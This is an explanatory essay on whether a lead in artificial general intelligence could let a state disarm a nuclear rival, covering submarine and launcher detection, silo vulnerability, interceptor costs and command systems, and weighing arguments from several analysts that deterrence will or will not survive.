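# How states might try to save their nuclear deterrent from AGI, and the dangers of doing so

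## How the ability to strike back keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking by making it expect nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The usual explanation for why they have mostly avoided open war with one another is that any attacker would expect ruinous damage in return. After their Geneva summit in November 1985, the American and Soviet leaders, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*). The American, Chinese and Russian leaders repeated the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, though according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented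 summit* (2026) they announced no arms-control talks.

Deterrence works only while the victim of an attack can hit back. Some analysts ask how long that ability will survive the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. A state with a large enough lead in AGI might find a way to prevent a rival from retaliating, or the rival might merely fear that it had. The rival could then try to save its deterrent in ways that make nuclear war more likely.

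### First strikes, second strikes and the last submarine

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for attacks on weapons and their command rather than on cities. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has been attacked. It is secure if no attacker can expect to prevent it.

An attacker has to fear the weapons that survive its strike, and the size of the arsenal beforehand is a poor guide to how many will. Suppose that a state owns 200 warheads and an attacker destroys 190 of them. Even after such an extraordinarily successful strike, the remaining ten warheads are enough to hit ten cities, and few political aims would justify losing ten cities. The literature therefore distinguishes a disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", which leaves the victim unable to retaliate,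 from damage limitation, the policy of destroying or intercepting as many enemy weapons as possible even if some get through. Damage limitation makes a nuclear war less terrible for the attacker, but the attacker's losses would still be heavy.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that survivability means a substantial part of a nuclear force would survive any attack the adversary could mount and last through the crisis or war that follows. Missile submarines come closest to this because they can stay submerged for months, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and their noise is faint against that of the ocean.

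The submarines also carry many warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that an American submarine missile carries four or five warheads on average. With twenty missiles, each submarine would carry 80 to 100 warheads, nearly all with a yield of 90 kilotons or more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking alongside Lalwani, said a submarine could carry 200, and concluded that a single one that escaped would probably deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory, which would hold even with far fewer warheads.

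Destroying all of a country's missile submarines is hard even when an attack on any one of them is likely to succeed. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten in a fleet is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives to strike back. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, the attacker fails almost one time in ten. But these figures assume that the attacker's successes are independent. Much of the worry about AGI is that they might not be, because a new sensing technique could expose every submarine at once and make ten hardly safer than one.

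The ability to strike back has never prevented every kind of conflict. Winter-Levy, following the strategists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on which side cares more about the dispute and will run the greater risk of escalation. As Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States and a nuclear threat over it would not have been credible. Pakistan's arsenal did not stop India from launching conventional strikes in May 2025 on air and missile bases that analysts believe to have nuclear missions, though Kristensen and Korda add that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. The ability to strike back therefore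 seems to protect a state's survival and most basic interests, and to limit how far a war goes, without guaranteeing peace. Losing it would still be a disaster for the state.

### How nine states protect their weapons

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, moving them, hiding them, or owning several kinds so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. A silo is a reinforced underground launch tube. An attacker can learn where it is but must hit it hard to destroy it. A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile and can shelter under netting, beneath bridges or in tunnels. Bombers can take off and scatter, but they are easy to damage on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and Russia dispersed many of these aircraft to other bases that same year.

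The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The stockpile is every warhead available to a country's armed forces. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Where the weapons are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental missiles, in silos and on mobile launchers; 13 submarines; about 60 bombers |
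| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 missiles in silos; 14 submarines; 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | About 320 new silos (more than 100 loaded); mobile launchers; 6 submarines; 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines; about 50 aircraft |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines, at least one always at sea |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft; 3 submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft |
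| Israel | 90 | 0 | About 50 land-based missiles; about 50 aircraft; probably some cruise missiles on submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |

Some of these numbers are much more certain than others. The American estimate builds on counts that the government declassified, most recently 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. For Pakistan and India, neither their own governments nor Western ones publish figures, and *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) warns that the estimates are very uncertain. It describes Israel as the most opaque of the nine nuclear powers.

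Britain has a modern deterrent, but on an ordinary day it has only one submarine hidden at sea, with about 40 warheads. In the arithmetic above, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each boat would therefore have a 95 per cent chance against the whole patrol. India may occasionally send a single armed submarine to sea, with perhaps a dozen warheads. Pakistan and North Korea have no operational missile submarines. Pakistan also stores its warheads apart from its launchers, which guards against accidents and unauthorised use but could let an attacker hit the depots before crews collect the warheads.

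China is harder to classify. It has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, yet it keeps most of its warheads in storage. The Pentagon expects the stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026). Whether a deterrent is thin also depends on who is attacking. A force that is ample against a regional neighbour may be fragile against the United States, and one that could survive an attack by a single great power might not survive an attack by two. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an order led by three nuclear powers as more volatile than the earlier one led by two.

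### Three ways to defeat a second strike

An attacker can try to prevent retaliation by destroying the victim's weapons, cutting the communications that would order their use, or intercepting them after launch. Lalwani distinguished these three methods in the 80,000 Hours interview, and most arguments about AI and deterrence are about whether AI would help an attacker with one or more of them.

To destroy the weapons, an attacker must locate every silo, bomber, mobile launcher and submarine, and hit them all before the victim can fire. Silos are easy to find, and they have become easier to destroy because one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to destroy because the attacker needs to know where they are when its weapons arrive, and an hour-old position may be useless. The attacker can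 also use non-nuclear weapons, as the Indian strikes and the Ukrainian drones show.

Disabling a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) leaves its weapons intact but idle. NC3 includes the satellites and radars that detect incoming missiles, the links that carry warnings to the leadership, and the links that carry launch orders to crews in the field. An attacker could jam or hack the links, destroy the command posts, or kill the people entitled to give the order. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can give it. Goldstein and Salib point to this as a possible single point of failure, at least until the new chain of command becomes clear. Whether such an attack prevents retaliation depends on how long it keeps orders from getting through, because a submarine that receives its orders a week late can still destroy a country.

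Interception, the third method, targets missiles already in flight. Large numbers of warheads can overwhelm missile defences, which is one reason to put several on each missile. But interception is much more effective when combined with the other two methods. A defence that would fail against 200 warheads might stop most of the ten that survived in the earlier example, and might stop even more if broken communications caused those ten to arrive one at a time. An attacker can therefore come close to a disarming strike without perfecting any one method, so the defender has the same reason to worry about modest advances in all three at once as about a major advance in one.

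### Why a lead in AGI might matter

Definitions of AGI vary. Goldstein and Salib use the one in the charter of the American AI company OpenAI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" work. Such systems would matter militarily because they could do research and their owner could run a great many copies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the result to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Goldstein and Salib ask what the Allies might have built in the Second World War with tens of millions of scientists as able as Robert Oppenheimer or Leo Szilard. A state that alone had such a workforce could use it to design missiles and directed-energy weapons, pilot millions of drones, or break into enemy networks.

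A state that leads in AGI would not necessarily be able to disarm a nuclear power. Turning research into hardware takes time, and no amount of intelligence changes how sound travels through water, which limits how well submarines can be detected. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI would nullify nuclear arsenals, but they and Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that the answer largely determines how much the leader can do with its lead. The leader can dictate terms to rivals that lose their secure second strike. If rivals keep it, the leader may still win proxy wars and grow very rich, but it cannot safely threaten their territory or the survival of their governments.

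### Actual and perceived loss, pre-emption and prevention

A state can be wrong about whether it still has a second strike. If a rival secretly learns to track all of its submarines, the state is in grave danger but does nothing because it doesn't know. If it wrongly believes the rival can track them, it may do something drastic for no reason. A government that overestimates its own ability to disarm an enemy is no longer deterred, even though the enemy can still retaliate.

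Uncertainty can therefore restrain an attacker while still worrying the defender. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling an American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He would presumably wonder whether the system was foolproof, and his doubt would protect China. But the Chinese leadership would have doubts of its own, and could not rely on the president's caution. Secrecy makes this worse, because states conceal both the positions of their submarines and the performance of the sensors used to find them. Kristensen and Korda find that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, which ended the declarations made under it.

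Fear of losing a deterrent can lead to two kinds of attack, which people often confuse. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its enemy is about to strike and would rather fire its missiles than lose them on the ground. When each side has this reason to go first, strategists call the situation crisis instability. A state attacks preventively when it sees no imminent strike but expects to be weaker later. The Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 were preventive with respect to nuclear weapons, since Iran had none to launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the first country to attain AGI might attack "preemptively" before its rivals attain it too, but by these definitions that attack would be preventive, because the motive is a future balance of power. The country that is behind could also want to attack preventively, while its own weapons still work.

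Reassurance about a rival's immediate intentions may calm a government that is considering a pre-emptive attack, but it does little for one considering a preventive attack because it fears what its rival will be able to do in, say, five years. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state sufficiently afraid of domination by AGI might also accept other grave risks, such as giving more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons or building a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically.

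## The case that a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear power

Goldstein and Salib argue that whether the winner of a race to AGI would rule the world, as people often assume, depends on nuclear weapons. If every nuclear power can still retaliate, the winner may start more proxy wars, but it will not rule the world. If the United States lost the race, for example, it probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own soil. If AGI does endanger the arsenals, the countries that are behind would take large risks to save them, and an accident with their weapons could hurt the winner as much as anyone. If their efforts failed, fear of retaliation would no longer give the strongest country a reason to keep the peace.

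Goldstein and Salib expect that threatened countries might spread launch authority, build dead hands, harden their arsenals, or threaten to set off a hidden stockpile large enough to cause nuclear winter.

The second half of this argument holds even if AGI could not disarm anyone, as long as governments fear that it could. A lead in AI might also expose some arsenals but not others, such as Pakistan's but not Russia's. Much therefore depends on which attacker could disarm which victim, how soon, and with what equipment.

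### Drones, sensors and the pace of research

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, expects "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability, to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. This is one of the boldest claims about AI and nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib point out that if he is right, the first country to build such AI would soon be the only one with nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute from the others or annex them.

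Drones are the weaker part of this idea. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also thinks that AI could make a disarming strike possible, but he doubts that drones could hunt missile trucks well. Russian and Chinese air defences could shoot most of them down, each drone can see only what is in its line of sight, and most fly slower than sound. Sending enough drones might solve the first two problems, but because they are slow, the first to appear on radar would alert the victim long before the rest arrived, unless the attacker had somehow smuggled the drones in beforehand.

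The other half of the claim is that a large lead in AI would produce many military advances in a short time. Nuclear deterrence has survived big technical changes before, partly because they came slowly enough for rivals to respond, according to the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. If the United States had possessed a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, each side would have been strongly tempted to attack before the balance changed.

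*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, illustrates the same worry with numbers. It supposes that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that the decade to 2040 brings a century's worth of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines to last for decades. Before the last one's first deployment, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected for the end of that submarine's life. The paper offers this only as an illustration and stresses how uncertain the technical future is. Faster research would also help an attacker only if much better sensors are physically possible in the ocean, and they may not be.

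### Six things an attacker would have to do

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more specific. He lists six requirements that an attacker would have to meet at the same time:

1. Keep the victim from launching on warning, that is, from firing when its sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands.
2. Find every missile submarine at sea, keep track of it, and destroy them all within minutes.
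3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers, which are easy to damage but hard to follow.
4. Destroy every silo, which takes something close to a direct hit.
5. Intercept the missiles that the victim still manages to fire.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use weapons that might kill tens of millions of people even in a one-sided war.

He thinks these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all would cost too much, not because any is physically impossible. AI would change that by making engineering work cheap.

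A disarming strike is easier if the victim suspects nothing. Pimpale notes in his longer study that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers at known airfields, and many of their submarines in port. The attacker then has to find only the few submarines at sea, but must still hit everything else before the victim can fire.

### Silos were losing their protection before AI

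Some of this work can be done without AI. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) argue that, because guidance has become so accurate, a first strike no longer has to fail or kill millions. In 2006 the two political scientists modelled an American surprise attack on Russia, which they chose as the hardest case. The attack succeeded in their model, although Cold War analysts had used the same kind of model to show that neither superpower could disarm the other.

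The figures behind this are striking. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief that the same two scholars wrote in 2017, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. Take an arsenal of 200 silos. At 90 per cent, an attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would use 400 warheads and leave about two missiles intact. At 9 per cent, it would have needed 49 warheads per silo, or 9,800 in all, to do as well. (Both sums assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others.)

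Disarming Russia would still take a great many warheads. Pimpale reports that the attack in the 2006 model used 2,890 warheads against 799 aimpoints, whereas the United States now deploys about 1,770. Weapons have become more accurate since then, so fewer would be needed, but an attacker might still have to bring some out of storage first, and the Russians could notice.

Accuracy also matters to the taboo because it allows smaller warheads: blast weakens so quickly with distance that halving the miss distance allows a warhead about one-eighth as powerful. According to *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), the source of Pimpale's figures, 5 kilotons is enough to destroy a silo if half of an attacker's warheads land within 50 metres of it. At 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons is enough. That is equivalent to 300 tons of TNT, about the yield of the smallest American nuclear weapon.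 The largest conventional bomb is equivalent to only three to five tons.

Less powerful warheads would produce far less fallout. A 1986 study that Pimpale cites estimated that half-megaton explosions at American missile silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people at once and another 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. He estimates that a disarming strike with 0.3-kiloton warheads would kill tens of thousands, a toll he considers within the range of wars that governments are willing to start.

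That estimate is his own, and it looks low. The same 1986 study put the immediate deaths from attacks on bomber bases at 4.2 to 6.7 million, because those bases are nearer cities. Smaller bombs would reduce this number too, but nearly all the warheads on American submarines are far too powerful. An attacker that wanted a "clean" strike would first have to build a new force of small, extremely accurate warheads.

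A state with a lead in AI might instead attack the silos with conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* (2022), a study for the Pentagon, projected that silos would become more vulnerable to precise conventional weapons in the medium term. Lieber and Press are more sceptical. A conventional weapon has to hit the silo itself, so bad weather or a jammed guidance system can save the missile inside, while a nuclear warhead can destroy it even with a near miss.

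### Submarines and missile trucks

Silos don't move, so hidden weapons are the main obstacle. Pimpale's argument relies on two kinds of satellite to find submarines. One uses synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. Under certain conditions it can detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. The other uses lidar, which sends pulses of light into the water and times their return, so it can find even a stationary submarine, to a depth of about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow any submarine the satellites found.

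These methods have large gaps. The radar works best on submarines that are moving fast or near the surface. Lidar does not work through cloud, and neither method works under sea ice, where Russian submarines often operate. A submarine moving slowly below 200 metres would be very hard to find with either. Pimpale writes in his shorter article that a dense constellation could expose submarines at scale, but in the longer study he concedes that no country can plausibly find all of another's submarines today, that no single method would be decisive, and that several run into hard physical limits. A submarine's magnetic signal, for example, weakens with the cube of distance. An attacker would have to combine all the methods and hope that their gaps did not overlap.

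The United States has tracked a great power's missile submarines before, using microphones, tapped cables and patient crews. The Belfer Center brief notes that at times during the Cold War, American submarines trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment. In the mid-1980s the commander of the US Pacific Fleet thought his forces could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. But the advantage did not last. In 2018 a retired senior American naval intelligence officer said the Navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines in a crisis, though Chinese submarines are noisier than Russian ones.

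Pimpale's best argument is that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build the surveillance network before its victim could build new submarines. He estimates two to four years for the network and five to seven for the submarines, even with AI doing most of the design. A victim that relied on new submarines would therefore face a window of vulnerability, a period in which the other side's means of attack have improved faster than its own means of survival. The victim could still change how it used its existing submarines, for instance by sending them deeper.

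Mobile launchers are easier to find because they travel by road. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, but commercial radar satellites can now image moving trucks. Pimpale believes the United States or China could use today's technology to build a satellite network that watches a whole country continuously, and the first American satellites for such a network are due in 2028. The launchers would then depend on decoys and covered roads, which the threatened state could put in place within months.

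### When an interceptor costs less than a missile

The economic part of the argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Suppose a country can add a missile to its arsenal for $1 million, and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If the country spends $100 million on a hundred more missiles, its rival must spend $1 billion to stop them, so the rival can never catch up and should not try to.

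Now suppose, as Pimpale does, that the rival has far better AI, which does most of its design, testing and paperwork. Its interceptors now cost $100,000 each, while missiles still cost $1 million each. The hundred missiles still cost $100 million, but stopping them costs only $10 million, so the country that is behind cannot save its deterrent just by buying more.

The example assumes a larger saving than Pimpale forecasts. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. The example's $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut.

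The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. The ground-based interceptors that now defend the United States each have about a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead, so it would take four to raise the chance to 96 per cent. A missile with four warheads would therefore require sixteen interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million, which is again more than the missile. Pimpale would answer that interceptors will become more accurate, that one rocket can carry dozens of small ones, and that it is better to hit the missile before it releases its warheads.

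His own figures for that last approach are discouraging, however. A rising missile burns for only a few minutes, so an interceptor in orbit has to be nearby at the right moment, and most will be over other parts of the Earth. Pimpale supposes that it takes 10,000 interceptors to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten that a submarine fires from the same place. He puts the price of the larger fleet at about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. Each extra missile in the submarine's salvo would therefore cost the attacker another $2 billion. The estimate also assumes that launch costs fall to $100 per kilogram, from around $1,600 today. At today's price, the launches alone would cost $160 billion.

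A superpower could afford even that over several years. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, and its planned Golden Dome system includes interceptors in orbit. But even cheap interceptors would mainly help after a first strike had destroyed most of the victim's missiles.

### Would AI make hardware ten times cheaper?

Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. He considers both mostly intellectual labour. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing what they sell, including white-collar work, welding, assembly and materials.

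If AI did all of the research and office work for free, the companies would still have to pay for production, which makes up the remaining 31 to 51 per cent of their costs. Their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut total costs by a factor of ten, AI would also have to eliminate between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs.

Pimpale reasonably answers that much of what a rocket company buys is other people's intellectual labour. A star tracker, a camera that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Testing and development account for much of the difference. Military products also cost more because of documentation and security clearances. A tenfold cost reduction would be possible if AI also cut costs at every supplier, but the company accounts are not enough to establish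 this.

Concrete and manual labour would become cheaper much more slowly. In the longer study, Pimpale predicts that the cost of an American ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but its silo costs about $21 million and AI would hardly change that. With one interceptor per silo, the total would fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests housing several interceptors together to spread the cost. He also admits that mass production may be hard to automate, because factories depend on unwritten knowledge.

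### Hacking the launch order

An attacker would also have to overcome launch on warning. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and Lieber and Press doubted that Russian leaders could assess an attack and respond in under fifteen. A cyberattack that delayed the launch order by a few minutes might therefore leave many missiles still in their silos when the attacker's missiles arrived.

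Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are not connected to a network, which leaves hackers little to attack, though the systems that carry launch orders might be easier to compromise. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But he cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities, as a sign that AI could help an attacker confuse the system, slow it down or make its operators doubt what they see.

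Mythos and other frontier models of 2026 make it more plausible that AI could find flaws in the old software that runs much of NC3. Whether an attacker could reach that software is a separate question. A model searching for vulnerabilities normally has a copy of the program, or at least a connection to the machine that runs it, and can try again when an attempt fails. Many NC3 systems have no connection to the internet, and their software is secret. An attacker would need a copy of the code, or a very good guess at it, and then a way into the system, perhaps through a supplier or a disgruntled employee.

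Attackers have crossed such gaps before. The computer worm Stuxnet spread to machines that had no internet connection. But a disarming strike is harder, because the intrusion must stay hidden for months or years and then work at a chosen minute, without a full rehearsal on the real system. If the victim notices somebody probing its network, it can repair the flaw and raise its alert level, and the attacker loses the chance of surprise.

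Jamming and bombing may be more dependable ways of delaying an order. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so the United States reaches its submarines with very low frequency transmitters. The large transmitters on land are easy targets. The aircraft that would replace them broadcast at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1,800 from the ground, so an enemy could jam their signals, and in peacetime they are probably parked. Silos are harder to isolate because buried cables are cheap to duplicate. Pimpale expects attacks on communications mostly to delay retaliation rather than prevent it, so the attacker would still have to find the weapons.

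### The size of the lead

Pimpale expects all this to become feasible in the mid-2030s. His AI forecast is, if anything, cautious. He cites measurements by the research group METR showing that the AI systems of 2026 can complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a person one hour, and he expects systems that can handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. If the task length doubled only once a year, much slower than the recent pace, it would reach sixteen hours, or two working days, by 2030.

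Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build the necessary hardware after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and he puts the current American lead over China at seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished launching its satellites. His scenario therefore depends on the lead growing. That could happen if AI speeds up its own development or if governments stop research secrets from leaking between laboratories, but neither is certain.

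A strike is easiest against a country that suspects nothing. But nobody can hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and Pimpale allows three to five years to build the defences. A rival that watched them go up would probably disperse its weapons. The attacker would then have to find and destroy dispersed weapons, which is harder, unless its defences were so good that the rival gave in without a fight.

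The case is strongest against a country that cannot use the extra time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has many more warheads but very little AI, so its weapons might gradually become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. The Belfer Center brief, which does not assume AGI, similarly concludes that the strongest countries should be able to keep their arsenals safe, while weaker ones will struggle.

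## The case that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI

People who expect deterrence to survive AGI start from the fact that an attacker has to meet nearly all of Pimpale's requirements at once, while the defender can keep its deterrent by defeating one or two of them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani defended this view in their 80,000 Hours interview, and the political scientist James Fearon makes a similar case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). All three accept that AI will improve sensors and weapons, but they think that hiding weapons will remain easier than finding them and that a leader would have little reason to trust an untried plan.

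Fearon means his argument to cover even superintelligence. If AGI can do anything physics allows, he says, every threat is possible and no policy can answer them all, so it is more useful to ask what AGI could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's coin toss in a closed room, because it would lack the necessary information however well it reasoned. For the same reason, it could not predict a submarine's next heading if the captain chose it by throwing dice. Dice don't help if a sensor can detect the submarine, though, so its safety depends largely on how good sensors can get.

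### Submarines

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next twenty years and beyond. Submarines are most often detected by sound, and detection software can miss a submarine or report one where there is only the noise of the sea. If a network of sensors made a million such judgements an hour and raised a false alarm only once in 10,000, its operators would have a hundred false alarms an hour to investigate. They could reduce that number by making the software less sensitive, but then it would miss the quietest submarines.

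Better software improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Larger microphone arrays and longer listening times also help, but the ocean distorts sound as it travels, which limits the gain from both. Stefanick doubts that better processing will make up for submarines getting quieter and the oceans getting noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Submarines also move while the enemy is looking for them. A searcher can find a stationary object by sweeping the sea in parallel strips, but a submarine may wander into a strip that the searcher has already covered. Stefanick says a random search takes about three times as long as a full sweep for a stationary target, and it never reaches certainty. (The standard formula for random search gives a 95 per cent chance of success after that time.)

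The searcher can instead send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes. But a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave. Its owner can also mislead the searcher by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Attaching a tracking device to the hull would avoid the search, but the owner would probably notice any signal strong enough to reach the searcher, and can inspect the hull with underwater robots.

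American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear and have to pass close to American allies, so they mostly stay in "bastions", areas near home that their own ships, aircraft and mines can protect. Stefanick argues that new sensors should help the defender of a bastion more than the attacker. Russia and China can install and repair microphones off their own coasts much more easily than the United States can, and can use them to find American attack submarines. The United States also had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

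Bastions are expensive, however. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018), China needs substantial conventional forces to guard its missile submarines, and its neighbours may see those forces as a bid for control of the South China Sea. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't reach them, although the enemy would know which lake to target.

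In his forecast, Stefanick assumes that the United States and its rivals will improve their undersea technology roughly in parallel. They would not do so if one of them had a large lead in AGI, so the forecast is much better evidence about ordinary competition between great powers than about that situation.

### Mobile launchers

Missile trucks have less room to hide, but cheap measures can make them much harder to hit. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, then fifteen minutes after a satellite last detected it, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At 80 kilometres an hour, the area would be four times as large, and an attacker would need about four times as many warheads to bombard all of it. The real gain is smaller because these trucks are so heavy that they mostly have to stay on good roads.

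AI helps the attacker by shrinking the area it has to search for launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Lalwani described several countermeasures from a paper by Thomas MacDonald, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, none of which requires advanced AI. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, move its launchers in short bursts at night or under cloud, and, in a crisis, attack the satellites used to find them.

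Decoys use up the attacker's warheads as well as its time. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States might need two or three warheads for one launcher in a forest if its information was slightly out of date. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 400 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers. At two warheads per target, the attacker would need 1,000 warheads, more than half the number the United States deploys. Vaddi also suggested saving warheads by using conventional drones that would wait near the launchers and strike as soon as the order came.

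Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar satellite system could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But even without accounting for AI, he concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large.

Netting and decoys are less useful against an enemy that can intercept radio signals. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), a launcher travels with guards and support vehicles, and most countries add to the communication within this group by keeping the warhead crew separate from the missile crew for safety. Russia protects its launchers with electronic warfare, but according to Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022), the launchers must stay in radio contact to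 receive the order to fire. Encryption can hide a message's contents, but an enemy that picks up the signal from several directions can still work out roughly where it came from.

Mobile launchers look considerably less safe than submarines. People who think mobile missiles are safe often cite the Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraqi launchers without a confirmed kill, but Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, consider this a poor guide. The Americans had not mapped the Iraqi hiding places beforehand, and the Iraqis sent their orders by landline and courier, which a nuclear power might find too slow. The aircraft also carried conventional bombs, so they had to find each launcher exactly, whereas a nuclear missile can destroy a launcher whose position is only approximately known.

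### Silos, missile defence and the launch order

Silos cannot be hidden, but an attacker may not know which ones hold missiles. China has loaded only about a third of its new silos, so an attacker that could not tell which ones would have to hit them all.

Missile defence faces a different detection problem, because a light decoy in space can look very much like a warhead. AI might learn to tell them apart, but it would need good data on enemy decoys, and Winter-Levy noted that the enemy could mislead it by changing how decoys behave in missile tests. He estimated that an American system could cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale replied that AI will make interceptors far cheaper. If he is right, cost becomes a weaker objection, but the system would still have to tell warheads from decoys.

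The American NC3 network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. An attacker who knows exactly where such a bunker is may still be unable to destroy it. Fearon adds that states can disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more rigorously and protect messages with random codes printed on paper. Britain and Russia have also made arrangements for retaliation if their leaders are dead.

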